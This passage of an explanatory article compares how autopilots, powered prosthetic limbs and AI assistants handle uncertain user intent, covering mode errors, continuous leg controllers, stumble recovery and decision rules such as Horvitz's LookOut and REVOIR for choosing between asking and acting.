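Research on airline cockpits explains why the vibrations matter. An autopilot can have many modes, and some change without a command from the pilot at that moment. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots used flight management systems, the computers that help guide an airliner along its route. The title of one of their papers is a pilot's question, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

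Mode awareness means knowing which mode the machine is in and, ideally, what it will do next. A user without it can make a mode error, an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats a mode error as a joint breakdown, because it requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently depending on its mode. The NASA paper *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode confusion to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and having trouble predicting what comes next.

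A crash in France is a well-known example of a suspected mode error. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 with 96 people on board hit high ground during a night approach to Strasbourg, as described in the report by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, this corresponded to about 800 feet per minute. But the autopilot could interpret the number they entered in two ways:

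| Autopilot mode | Meaning of "−3.3" | Rate of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | Descend at 3.3 degrees | About 800 feet per minute |
| Vertical speed | Descend at 3,300 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |

The aircraft descended about four times as fast as the crew intended. The Aviation Safety Network presents the wrong mode as the established cause, but *Airbus A320-111*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, says only that the crew may have selected vertical speed mode by mistake. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, from the German research group RVS, also says the inquiry did not definitively establish how the steep descent began.

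A powered leg responds differently to the same movement in stair ascent and stair descent, so an ordinary step can become a mode error. Wearers who select the mode manually usually know which one the leg is in because they have just chosen it, but a classifier can change the mode without any deliberate action on their part, so they depend more on feedback. The man in the Michigan study found the vibrations hard to notice even when his own swipes had caused them, and an unexpected vibration might be even harder to interpret.

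The wrist flick could also cause confusion because its effect depends on which mode came before and how long ago the change happened, whereas a swipe from the stair-ascent quadrant always selects stair ascent and can be repeated without harm. For example, a classifier might wrongly switch from walking to stair ascent and, a second later, to stair descent. If the wearer notices only the second change and flicks, the leg goes back to stair ascent, which is also wrong.

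### Gestures for a hand that works by itself

Zaman, Shi and Jiang (2025), in *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures*, let people command a prosthetic hand that otherwise acts on its own. A neural network uses a wrist camera and touch sensors to decide when to grasp and release. Such systems usually treat closeness to a surface as a sign that the user wants to let go, so it is hard to release an object in mid-air.

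Fourteen able-bodied people and a 61-year-old man born with a limb difference tried three gestures detected by a motion sensor on the arm or shoulder. The elbow flap and shoulder shrug each worked about 95% of the time, and the wrist shake worked 88% of the time. Ten of the 15 preferred the elbow flap. Twelve of the 15, including the man with the limb difference, then used it to compare three ways of sharing control.

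| Who decides | Successful grasps | Successful releases | Feeling of control, out of 5 | Votes for daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grasps and releases | 93% | 78% | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Hand grasps, user releases | 91% | 96% | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| User grasps and releases | 95% | 96% | 4.17 | 3 |

The half votes come from people who couldn't choose between two options. Letting users control the release fixed the hand's main weakness, a statistically significant improvement. Letting them control the grasp as well added little, and this fully manual option got the fewest votes. People liked the fully automatic hand as much as the shared arrangement, even though the automatic hand failed on more than one release in five. Zaman and colleagues suggest that people valued the lower effort, but that novelty may have made the automatic hand more appealing. The man with the limb difference was most comfortable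 with manual control because it was predictable, but said he would prefer the automatic hand for daily use if it became more reliable.

None of these three arrangements required the user to overrule the hand. In the shared arrangement, the software paused the neural network once the grip was secure and waited for the user's gesture. The results therefore support assigning particular decisions to the user in advance. Zaman and colleagues also built an override, in which a gesture immediately reverses whatever the hand is doing. Only the man with the limb difference tried it, informally, and he preferred it to the other three.

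Participants made their gestures after a spoken cue, so the success rates don't measure how often an ordinary arm movement would open the hand by accident. The elbow flap could also cause mode errors, because it closes an open hand and opens a closed one. A user who thinks the first flap didn't register and repeats it could drop the object.

### Is a swipe fast enough?

An override makes automation safer only if the person can use it before harm occurs. Someone supervising a software agent may have minutes to interrupt it, but in the 2012 pilot study on the powered knee, wrong modes began to feel unstable after 200 milliseconds.

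The watch's mean delay of 128 milliseconds would use up most of that time. Lang and colleagues estimated this delay as half of a signal's round-trip time between the watch and the leg, so it excludes the wearer's reaction time. Only 72 milliseconds would remain for the wearer to feel the error, recognise it and swipe. The delay had a standard deviation of 47 milliseconds, so a signal one standard deviation slower than average would leave only 25 milliseconds.

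People typically need around 200 milliseconds to begin responding to a signal they expect. If the wearer took another 300 milliseconds to reach the watch and swipe, the correction would arrive after 628 milliseconds, more than three times the allowed delay. A wrist flick would avoid the reach, but the correction would still take 328 milliseconds even if the flick itself took no time. A flick may also be less reliable than a swipe. The wrist shake was the least reliable gesture in the hand study, although those participants were shaking a prosthetic hand that was sometimes holding an object.

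The 200 milliseconds comes from one man walking on level ground, so it is not a fixed limit. A person going down stairs may have less time.

Switching back can be risky too. Lang and colleagues designed the leg's controllers to change modes without a sudden jump in movement or torque. However, the ramp experiment showed that even a correct switch can unbalance people whose weight is on the leg. Delaying the switch until a safer phase would prolong the error.

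The leg could also alert the wearer to each change and allow time to veto it. The Chicago group's 90-millisecond wait is too short for this, because the watch's signal delay alone is longer. A wait long enough for a human decision would probably make many correct switches come too late.

The watch would be more useful for errors that last several steps. On the Chicago leg, for example, a swipe could select a mode that the classifier couldn't reach directly after a wrong decision. The three-second limit on the wrist flick is long enough to correct the next step. A wearer could also choose the mode before starting down a staircase and keep the classifier from changing it until they reached the bottom. This would prevent the error, but the wearer would have to know in advance where the classifier was likely to fail.

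## Legs that adjust continuously instead of switching modes

Another way to deal with wrong guesses is to limit their effect by letting the controller revise them before the step is over. Instead of a mode classifier, whose decision can last for most of a stride, several groups have built controllers that recalculate the joints' behaviour many times a second.

Cortino and colleagues smooth the switch between modes by gradually varying the joints' impedance through the stance that links the floor to the stairs, which avoids a sudden change under the wearer's weight. But Sullivan, Cowan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unified Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Enables Walking, Stairs, Transitions* that earlier controllers that blended walking with stair climbing still had to classify the intended transition correctly.

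### One set of rules for floors, stairs and chairs

The controller that Sullivan and colleagues built at the University of Utah has only two states, contact and no contact, and no mode classifier. The leg enters the contact state when the load on it rises above 120 newtons, about the weight of 12 kilograms, and leaves it when the load falls below 80 newtons. Between those values the leg stays in its current state, so a load hovering around one threshold doesn't make it switch back and forth.

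During contact, the knee torque has three parts. One straightens the knee to lift the body, one bends it slightly in late stance to start the swing, and one is damping, which keeps the knee from buckling. The lifting part depends on how bent the knee is when the foot lands:

peak lifting torque (Nm) = 1.2 × knee angle at landing (degrees)

When the foot lands on a stair, the knee is well bent, and at 60 degrees the peak torque is 72 Nm. On level ground the knee lands nearly straight, and at 10 degrees the peak is only 12 Nm. The same rule helps the wearer stand up from a chair, where the knee also starts bent, so the controller doesn't need to distinguish a chair from a staircase.

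The leg still measures the landing angle only once per contact and uses that value until the contact ends. But a small error in the angle has a small effect. If the reading were 5 degrees too high, the peak torque would be 6 Nm too high, whereas a classifier that confuses two modes changes all the settings at once.

In swing, the controller blends two movements. In the walking movement, the knee straightens smoothly from its angle at toe-off. In the climbing movement, the knee follows the thigh and bends further as the wearer lifts it. The target is

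knee angle = (1 − w) × walking angle + w × climbing angle

The controller first sets the weight w from the knee's angle at toe-off. It sets w to 1 if the knee is bent less than 8 degrees, as at the end of a climbing step, and to 0 if it is bent more than 15 degrees, as in walking. This estimate is likely to be wrong on a transition, because someone approaching a staircase leaves the floor with a walking step. The controller therefore revises w every 2 milliseconds. If the thigh is more than 35 degrees forward and still rising, and the knee is bent more than 20 degrees, w goes up by 0.016. If the thigh is lower and moving slowly, w goes down by 0.008.

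In this invented example, a wearer starts a walking step and then lifts the thigh to reach a stair. For simplicity, the walking angle stays at 40 degrees and the climbing angle at 70.

| Time since the thigh passed the threshold | w | Target knee angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | 40° |
| 50 ms | 0.4 | 52° |
| 100 ms | 0.8 | 64° |
| 125 ms | 1 | 70° |

The wearer corrects the leg by lifting the thigh, as climbing a stair requires anyway. A full change back to the walking movement takes 250 milliseconds, about half of a swing, so a correction that begins late may not finish before the foot lands.

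Three above-knee amputees tested the controller, each with more than ten hours' experience of earlier versions. They walked on slopes and uneven ground, climbed stairs, and switched between walking and climbing with either leg first. On the first stair, the prosthetic knee bent to 67 degrees on average, compared with 90 in able-bodied people, but all three participants cleared the step. One participant then wore the leg across a parking lot, over grass and through a campus store. In 3 minutes and 11 seconds, he took about 130 strides and made nine transitions without tripping or scuffing his foot.

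He had practised the route three times, and 130 strides is a short test. A leg that made an error on 1% of strides would still have about a 27% chance of completing the route without one. Only two of the strides were down stairs, where the controller may also be weakest because it uses the same damping as for sitting down, even though one leg has to lower the body on stairs and both legs share the work when sitting.

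### Replacing the mode with a slope

In *A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy of a Robotic Lower Limb* (2026), Kim, Zhou and colleagues at Georgia Tech kept the spring-and-damper rule but replaced the mode with the slope of the terrain. They put ramps and stairs on one scale, from a 35-degree descent to a 35-degree ascent. A staircase with steps 178 millimetres high, for example, counts as 35 degrees.

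The researchers fitted smooth surfaces to recordings of able-bodied people on 17 slopes. These surfaces give the angle and torque of each joint for any slope and any point in the stride. The researchers used them to work out the stiffness, damping and rest angle that a prosthesis would need. On a slope between two recorded ones, the leg uses intermediate values, so nobody has to tune a new mode.

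The controller still uses four gait states, two in stance and two in swing. Many controllers switch from early to late stance when the ankle reaches a set angle, but the best angle differs between terrains. Kim and colleagues put sensors on both legs so that the controller switches to late stance when the intact foot passes the prosthetic one, which works on any slope. If the switch comes too early or too late, the leg spends part of a stance in the wrong phase, but it keeps the settings for the correct slope and moves on at the next gait event.

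A small error in the estimated slope should also do little harm. As the leg takes the weight on the way down, the controller keeps the knee's rest angle at a fraction of its actual angle, from 0.70 on the gentlest slopes to 0.99 on the steepest. If the controller treated a 24-degree staircase as 19 degrees, the fraction would fall from about 0.90 to 0.86. With the knee bent 20 degrees, this would move the rest angle by 0.8 degrees and, at a stiffness of 3 Nm per degree, change the torque by 2.5 Nm.

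Mistaking up for down would be far worse. On level and rising ground, the rest angle follows a preset path instead of tracking the knee, so the rule changes near zero slope. The change is probably slight there because the knee is nearly straight when the foot lands on level ground. But on a steep staircase, getting the direction wrong could be as serious as choosing the wrong mode.

The trial can't show how often that would happen, because the researchers supplied the slope and the leg did not estimate it. Ten above-knee amputees walked on level ground, on ramps of up to 13 degrees and on stairs of 15 to 35 degrees. The recordings had not included the 13-degree ramp or the 15-degree stairs, but the leg's movements there fitted the trend across the slopes on either side. This is good evidence that one continuous set of rules can cover all these slopes, though not that a leg can apply them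 without being given the slope. To correct itself within a stride, a future version would need to keep re-estimating the slope as the wearer moves.

The knee followed its targets closely, but the ankle's peak torque averaged only 75% of the target going up and 56% going down. The foot-passing rule may be partly responsible, because it can start late stance before the ankle has bent far enough to load its imaginary spring. A threshold on the ankle's angle would have prevented that, but each mode would have needed a different threshold.

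### From sensors straight to motors

In the same laboratory, Shim and colleagues built a leg controlled by two neural networks, which do not calculate a slope or impedance settings. The networks receive 28 sensor signals covering the last 1.87 seconds. One sets the torque at the knee and ankle during stance. During swing, the other predicts the path of both joints over the next 300 milliseconds. The leg updates its commands 100 times a second. The networks learned from more than 29,000 steps that 18 above-knee amputees took on legs with conventional impedance controllers.

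The only explicit decision is whether the leg is bearing weight. Shim and colleagues argue that an error in this decision, unlike a mode error, is brief because the load sensor corrects it the next time its reading crosses the threshold. This is convincing for a stray reading, but a faulty load sensor could keep the leg in the wrong state.

The networks still have to infer terrain and speed from the sensor signals, though they output neither. When the one amputee tested walked up to a staircase, the cue was the lift of the thigh. If a wearer changed their mind and lowered the thigh, the commands could change too, but the earlier readings would stay in the input for almost two seconds.

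Errors can grow even when a controller updates frequently. On recorded steps, the predicted ankle angle differed from that of a conventional controller by about 1 degree. When the networks drove the leg, the difference grew to 3.1 degrees because small deviations altered the next sensor readings, which altered the next commands. Classifiers also perform worse when controlling a leg than on recorded steps, but a continuous controller's errors can accumulate without any visible switch between modes.

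The networks can also adjust the leg's help in the wrong direction as the user's speed changes. Three able-bodied people tested the leg alongside the amputee, and one of them, who had never used it before, loaded it in an unusual way. Across the whole range of speeds, the ankle pushed less as this person walked faster, though no single step was an obvious error. For someone weighing 80 kilograms, the trend amounts to about 15 Nm less torque at 0.8 metres per second than at 0.4, whereas the other three participants' average trend amounts to about 27 Nm more.

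On upward ramps, the knee bent less at landing than it had in the training data, especially on gentle slopes. Shim and colleagues suspect that the networks were biased towards level walking because they were trained on much more of it. Wearers might adapt to a steady bias more easily than to occasionally being put in the wrong mode, but adapting could take extra effort on every step, as it did for some of the exoskeleton wearers.

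### Leaving the correction to the wearer

*Environment-Aware and Human-Cooperative Swing Control for Lower-Limb Prostheses* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that uses both a camera and the wearer's hip movement to guide the leg's swing. The camera measures any obstacle just before the foot leaves the ground, and the controller raises the toe above it. The knee's speed follows the wearer's hip throughout the swing. The controller sets no landing point, so the wearer can step over a box or onto it without indicating which.

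Three able-bodied people wearing the leg on an adaptor made more than 150 steps over boxes and 30 onto them. Every step succeeded when the camera had the box in view. When a box was beyond the camera's range of about a metre, the controller assumed level ground, and the toe hit the box late in the swing. The controller used a measurement taken before toe-off and could not correct it with a later one, so even in a leg without modes, one bad measurement could affect the whole swing.

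Direct muscle control gives the wearer more authority. Usually, the joint's torque or position depends on how strongly the remaining muscles contract. For example, a stronger signal from the calf makes a motorised ankle push the toes down harder. The controller doesn't need to identify the terrain. Fleming and colleagues explain that direct control also makes errors easier to correct. A wearer who gets too much push can relax the muscle and learn from the result. With a classifier, the wearer may not notice the error, and if they do, they can't easily tell which muscles to use differently.

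Direct control also allows movements that no one has programmed a mode for. Fleming and colleagues describe a below-knee amputee who used it to brace the ankle before an expected disturbance, which improved stability. But not everyone has suitable muscle signals. After a conventional amputation, muscles that once opposed each other may tense together when the person intends to use only one. When researchers asked below-knee amputees to tense their shin and calf muscles in various proportions, one had extensive control, while some could activate only one muscle at a time.

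Surgeons can prepare the limb for this kind of control. In one operation, they join opposing muscles so that when one contracts the other stretches, which restores some sense of the joint's position. In another, they connect a cut nerve to a muscle that no longer has a joint to move, so that after an above-knee amputation, for example, a thigh muscle can provide the signal for a prosthetic ankle.

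Song, Hsieh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested a muscle-controlled ankle with seven below-knee amputees who had had the experimental muscle-joining operation (*Continuous neural control of a bionic limb restores biomimetic gait after amputation*, 2024). The amputees' top walking speed was 41% higher than that of a matched group who hadn't had the operation. But the groups were small, and matching can't remove every other difference between them. In 2025, the MIT group extended the approach to a powered knee. Two above-knee amputees had both joined muscles and a bone-anchored implant that carried wires from electrodes in those muscles.

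The drawback of this arrangement is that the wearer has to do the correcting. In 2021, Fleming and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how the type of control affects mental effort. They expected direct control to take more thought at first and less with practice. Sensor faults also have more immediate effects. A wearer may be able to compensate for a weak signal by contracting the muscle harder, but a knee that relied on muscle signals alone for support could give way if it lost them in mid-stance.

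### What a wearer can see and change

When a leg has explicit modes, a watch can display the current mode and let the wearer change it. Continuous control can lose this advantage. The Georgia Tech slope controller would keep much of it, because its slope is a single number that a screen could show and the wearer could correct before starting down a staircase. The Utah leg's blending weight is also a single number, but it can change completely within a swing, too fast for anyone to read.

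The end-to-end networks have no such number. Shim and colleagues analysed them and found that one reading from the load sensor accounted for about 72% of the rise in ankle torque above its resting level. Setting that reading to zero in recorded data cut the predicted peak torque by 76%. This helps explain why the new user's unusual way of loading the leg reversed the effect of speed. An engineer can use this analysis after the test, but the wearer couldn't have used it to predict what the ankle was about to do.

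Wearers of a continuous leg may need a separate override less often, because their own movements steer the leg, but only if they can make those movements. With the published Utah settings, someone with a weak hip who couldn't raise the thigh past 35 degrees during the swing might not get the extra knee bend needed on the first stair. A manual stair setting would help that person, even on a leg that otherwise had no modes.

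Continuous legs are also harder to compare with mode-switching legs. They have no modes, and so no misclassified steps to count, so researchers have to judge the joints' movements and torques, or the wearer's stability. None of these three trials compared falls or wearers' sense of instability with those on a mode-switching leg. Kim and colleagues compared the joint movements their controller produced with those from an earlier mode-based controller, but the participants, protocol and hardware differed. The claim that continuous adjustment is safer therefore rests mostly on how the controllers work, with little direct evidence from wearers.

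### Acting before the wearer can

When someone wearing a prosthetic leg trips, they have no time to signal what they want. When an able-bodied person's foot catches on something early in the swing, they usually lift it over the obstacle in the same step. Later in the swing, they tend to put the foot down and clear the obstacle with the next step. A passive prosthetic knee can't bend itself, so people who wear one can seldom lift the foot over the obstacle in the same step.

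*A preliminary study of the efficacy of bimodal versus unimodal stumble recovery* (King, Eveld and colleagues, 2026) describes a powered knee that can either lift or lower the foot after a trip. After detecting an impact, the controller tracks the thigh and shin for 20 milliseconds, then reinforces the movement that the collision has started. It lifts the foot only if the evidence for lifting is clear, and otherwise lowers it. The controller chooses before the wearer reacts, since reflexes begin about 60 milliseconds after a trip at the earliest and a voluntary response takes more than 160.

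Three above-knee amputees in harnesses walked on a treadmill while steel blocks tripped them at unpredictable moments. The researchers compared this controller with one that always lowered the foot, and recorded 69 trips in all. The table covers trips early in the swing, when lifting should help most. A recovery counted as successful if the wearer needed little support from the harness.

| Participant | Recovered when the leg could lift or lower | Recovered when the leg always lowered | Lifts the wearer abandoned |
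|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 6 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 0% | 2 |

The controller's choice suited the physics of the collision but did not always match the wearer's habits. Participants 2 and 3 sometimes put the foot down after the leg had begun to lift it. This happened nine times, including one trip slightly later in the swing, and six of those recoveries failed. Only one recovery failed when the wearer went along with the lift. Participant 2 was born without part of the leg and had probably never lifted that foot over an obstacle in this way, and participant 3 had used a prosthesis for nearly 50 years.

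All three participants' upper bodies tended to pitch forward less when the controller could select the leg's response than with the lowering-only controller, though only one of these differences was statistically significant. Everyone tested the lowering-only controller first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

In a paper published two months later, King and colleagues compared the two-response powered knee with the same people's own passive knees. The powered knee never buckled, but it did not reduce failed recoveries overall. Participant 1 recovered from every trip on the powered knee and from half on his own. Participant 3 recovered from only half of his trips on the powered knee but from all of them on his own, where he turned sideways and side-stepped until he regained his balance, which kept the knee from buckling. The comparison is rough because some participants had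 only three or four trips on their own knees, and all of them were far more used to those knees.

Delaying the first decision would not solve the mismatch, because the leg has to start helping before it can detect the wearer's intention. King and colleagues suggest adding a second decision soon after the first, so that the leg can switch from lifting to lowering. They also suggest tying the knee's angle to the thigh's, so that the knee would straighten again if the wearer abandoned the lift. The Utah leg already links the two angles this way when its wearer climbs stairs, but King and colleagues have not yet tested either idea on someone who is tripping.

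## An assistant that weighs asking against acting

An AI assistant usually has time to ask what a user means, whereas a prosthetic leg that catches a stumble must act before its wearer can signal anything. Someone who types "move me to a later flight" loses little if the assistant replies with a question. But an assistant also has to consider far more possible intentions than a leg does. The Chicago leg chose among a handful of locomotion modes, while "later" could mean this evening, tomorrow morning or whichever later flight is cheapest. A request that fits several intentions is underspecified, and the assistant must decide whether its best guess is good enough to act on.

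### When to act on a guess

Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gave a rule for deciding whether an assistant should act, ask or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email a user opened in Outlook and offered to schedule any meeting it mentioned. A text classifier, trained at first on 500 emails that concerned scheduling and 500 that didn't, estimated the probability that the user would want the calendar. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

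The program could make two mistakes: acting when the user didn't want it to, or failing to act when the user did. Call the cost of an unwanted action L and the cost of missed help B. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, acting has the higher expected value when

p × B > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (L + B)

Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0, a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9. The assistant should then act only if its confidence is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on average, while at 85% it is worth 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5. If an undo command cuts the loss to 1, the threshold falls to 50%. An assistant that is 80% sure which file the user means should therefore rename it, since that can be undone, but shouldn't permanently delete it.

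The harm from acting wrongly or failing to help also depends on the user's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window is more annoying to someone absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold, and less annoying on a large screen, which lowers it. Missed help matters more to a user in a hurry, so the threshold falls. LookOut's design also made wrong guesses less disruptive. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish the job.

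### The price of a question

Now suppose the user definitely wants something done, the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1 but always reveals the right action. Asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 whatever p is. With a loss of 9 for a wrong action, acting is worth 10p − 9, which exceeds 0.9 only when p is above 99%. If the user can undo the action, acting is worth 2p − 1, and the threshold is 95%. The table also includes a question with a larger penalty.

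| | Wrong action loses 9 | Wrong action loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No question possible | Act above 90% | Act above 50% |
| Question costs 0.1 | Act above 99% | Act above 95% |
| Question costs 0.5 | Act above 95% | Act above 75% |

An undo command lowers the threshold by 40 percentage points when the assistant cannot ask questions. The reduction is only four points when questions burden the user little, because asking is then nearly always better than accepting even a small risk of error. A designer who underestimates how much questions burden the user will therefore build an assistant that asks far too many.

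LookOut's user might not want any help, in which case asking gains nothing. Asking is therefore worth p − 0.1, and the thresholds for acting become 98.9% without undo and 90% with it. Below 10%, the program should stay silent. Horvitz's scheme likewise uses silence at low probabilities, a question at intermediate ones and action at high ones.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to assistants that make a series of decisions. Silence becomes more valuable because an assistant that waits can observe more and act later. LookOut already used this in a limited way by giving people more time to read long emails before it offered help, much as the Chicago leg gained accuracy by delaying its decision. Tang and colleagues also show that a single confidence threshold can fail because two actions may be equally likely to match what the user wants but differ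 in how much harm they would do if they didn't. A question has no informational value if no answer would change what the assistant does next.

### A game with one hidden goal

Horvitz's rule needs a list of goals and a probability for each, which is manageable for a calendar program but not for an assistant that accepts any typed request. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that makes the same comparison for open-ended language.

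REVOIR builds on the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2016. The game has two players, a person and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal, θ, that only the person knows at the start. The assistant therefore has a reason to learn θ, but only as far as knowing it improves the result for the person. It treats everything the person says or does as evidence about θ.

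In the version that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use, the players take turns, and the user opens with a request. The assistant can ask a question, send an answer or act on the outside world. The shared reward is

reward = value of the final result, given θ − cost of the exchange

The cost covers reading questions, writing answers and receiving a wrong action, and the user can adjust it.

To choose its best move, the assistant needs a model of how a user with each possible goal would behave. Once that model is fixed, only the assistant's choices are left to solve for, and the game becomes a planning problem in which the user's goal is hidden. Solving it exactly is infeasible when goals and messages can be any text, so REVOIR approximates the solution by looking one exchange ahead.

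### How REVOIR chooses

REVOIR starts by forming a belief, which is a set of possible intentions with a weight for each. In principle, Bayes' rule determines the weights:

new weight of θ ∝ old weight of θ × probability that a user with goal θ would say this

In the question-answering tests, a language model instead proposes five interpretations of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores so they add up to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use these scores rather than the model's own word probabilities, which often change with irrelevant features such as typing errors and text length.

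One of their examples is the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant believes the user means the 1947 film with probability 0.7 and the remake with probability 0.3. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1.

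If the first answer ends the conversation, naming Gwenn is worth 0.7. REVOIR values the question "Which version?" by simulating how a user with each intention would reply, updating the belief and working out how good the next answer would be. Here the next answer would be right in both cases, so the value of information, meaning the expected improvement from the reply, is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. After subtracting the 0.1 cost of asking, the question is worth 0.9, so REVOIR asks it instead of naming Gwenn.

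The result changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Naming Gwenn still succeeds 70% of the time. In the other 30%, the user says they meant the remake, and the assistant gets it right on the second attempt:

value of acting = 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

This is more than the 0.9 from asking, so REVOIR answers at once. The correction supplies the same information as a reply to the question would, but the user has to provide it only when the guess is wrong. If a wrong answer reduced the value by a further 0.3, acting would be worth 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88, and asking would be better.

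Users often want more than a fact, and an assistant could ask many different questions. REVOIR generates five candidate questions, simulates one reply to each question under each interpretation, and compares the value of the best question with the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the leading interpretation, or 0.3 in the example.

The common approach instead picks the question with the highest information gain, the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user's intention. Suppose the assistant can't tell whether the user means the black-and-white original or a colourised copy. A question would settle this, so its information gain is high. But the answer is Gwenn either way, so REVOIR would assign the question no value and wouldn't ask it.

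### Tests on ambiguous questions and household tasks

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous questions from CondAmbigQA. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The first answer was final in the first two columns of figures, and the simulated user could correct it in the last two. "Exchanges" counts questions and corrections together.

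| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Exchanges, corrections allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct: reason in words, then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is below a set level | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Information gain minus cost, small word budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
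| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| ReAct, given the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

The methods that ask questions score similarly. On this model, plain ReAct does slightly better than REVOIR with a small budget. A version of ReAct that took a majority vote over 20 samples reached 0.564 when the answer was final, but it used more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting. REVOIR's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer exchanges. With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it also gave better answers than every version of ReAct when the first answer was final.

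REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer total exchanges when users could correct it. With the large budget, it asked 2.58 questions instead of 5.57 and received 1.27 corrections. The total fell at six of the seven budgets tested but rose slightly at the smallest, from 1.94 to 2.24.

More reasoning did not make models better at recognising when to ask. Above low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct requested very few clarifications. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to its first interpretation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided having to ask or guess by answering several interpretations at once. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions. With some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the interactive methods. However, the scoring didn't penalise length, and a reader who wanted one name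 might rate those answers lower. Listing every interpretation is also impossible when the request is for an action, such as changing a booking.

The other test, ADAPT, used simulated cooking tasks in a household with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score was the share of these preferences that the result satisfied. Given examples of users' preferences to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% for users in those examples and 56.0% for new users. A model that earlier researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

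REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about six points. The examples seem to have provided the extra points by helping it guess preferences it hadn't asked about. Without them, REVOIR scored 51.5% and 49.5%, about the same as always asking, so better questions may not explain the gain. Still, matching an assistant that always asks with an eleventh of the questions spares the user a lot of answering.

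REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead. If two answers are useful only in combination, neither question looks worthwhile by itself, so REVOIR may ask neither. For instance, knowing a traveller's budget may not change the choice of hotel until the assistant also knows the dates.

### Training a model to ask

REVOIR simulates many conversations before each decision and needs no training. Other researchers train a model to produce good questions directly, which requires a way to score each question.

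Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to interrupt a customer-service agent when a question might help. The researchers knew the user's true goal during training, so they could measure the probability the model assigned to a written statement of that goal before and after the exchange. The reward was the increase in log-probability per token (a short piece of text that models process). Even a polite, fluent question received no reward if it didn't make the goal easier to predict.

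They tested the clarifier on τ-bench, where an agent uses software tools to serve simulated retail and airline customers. The agent completed 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier, 14.9% with an untrained one and 17.8% with the trained one. The untrained model interrupted 4.2 times per task and the trained one 1.3 times, so the untrained model's poor questions took effort and may even have done harm. A third clarifier, rewarded for questions that another language model judged to be good, did as well as theirs on retail tasks but fell to 8.0% on airline tasks, which it had not trained on. There are only 50 airline tasks, so each is worth two percentage points and these differences are imprecise even when averaged over three runs.

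The reward measures progress towards the user's whole goal, so it could still favour questions that don't affect the next action. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used a reward closer to the final result. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it had recovered.

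When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%. The trained model was no better at guessing, so the improvement came from asking better questions. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered fewer details.

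Misreading a request wastes more time when the task is long. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, consider assistants that may spend half an hour searching and writing a report. A product manager who asks for a report on research agents may care only about commercial products, and a survey of academic designs would waste the whole run. They trained a model to ask about such preferences before the search begins, first on prepared dialogues and then with a simulated user that penalised repeated or irrelevant questions. They report that the reports matched users' needs better, and that the benefit was larger when the assistant doing the research was more capable. In Horvitz's terms, even a fairly confident assistant should ask here, because a wrong action can lose half an hour and a question takes only a few seconds.

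### Asking the user or checking the world

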